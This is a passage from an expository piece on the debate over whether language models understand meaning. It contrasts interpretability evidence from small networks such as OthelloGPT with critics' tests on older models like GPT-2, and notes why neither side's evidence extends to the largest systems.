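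Researchers know much less about how those systems work inside. For OthelloGPT and TaxiGPT, they have the complete training data and can meet Bender's demand, but these networks don't use language. The language models whose inner workings they have studied most thoroughly, such as GPT-J and Llama 3, are small or several years old. The critics' examples are often older still. For example, Bender and Koller tested the bear emergency on GPT-2, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!" as its reply.

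Neither side can simply extend its evidence to the largest models. Even in Othello, the result depends on the network's depth. Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that deeper networks use their internal representation of the board to choose moves, while shallow ones do not. The strongest systems are far larger than these networks and often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. An analysis of how a network produces a single token leaves out most of that process.
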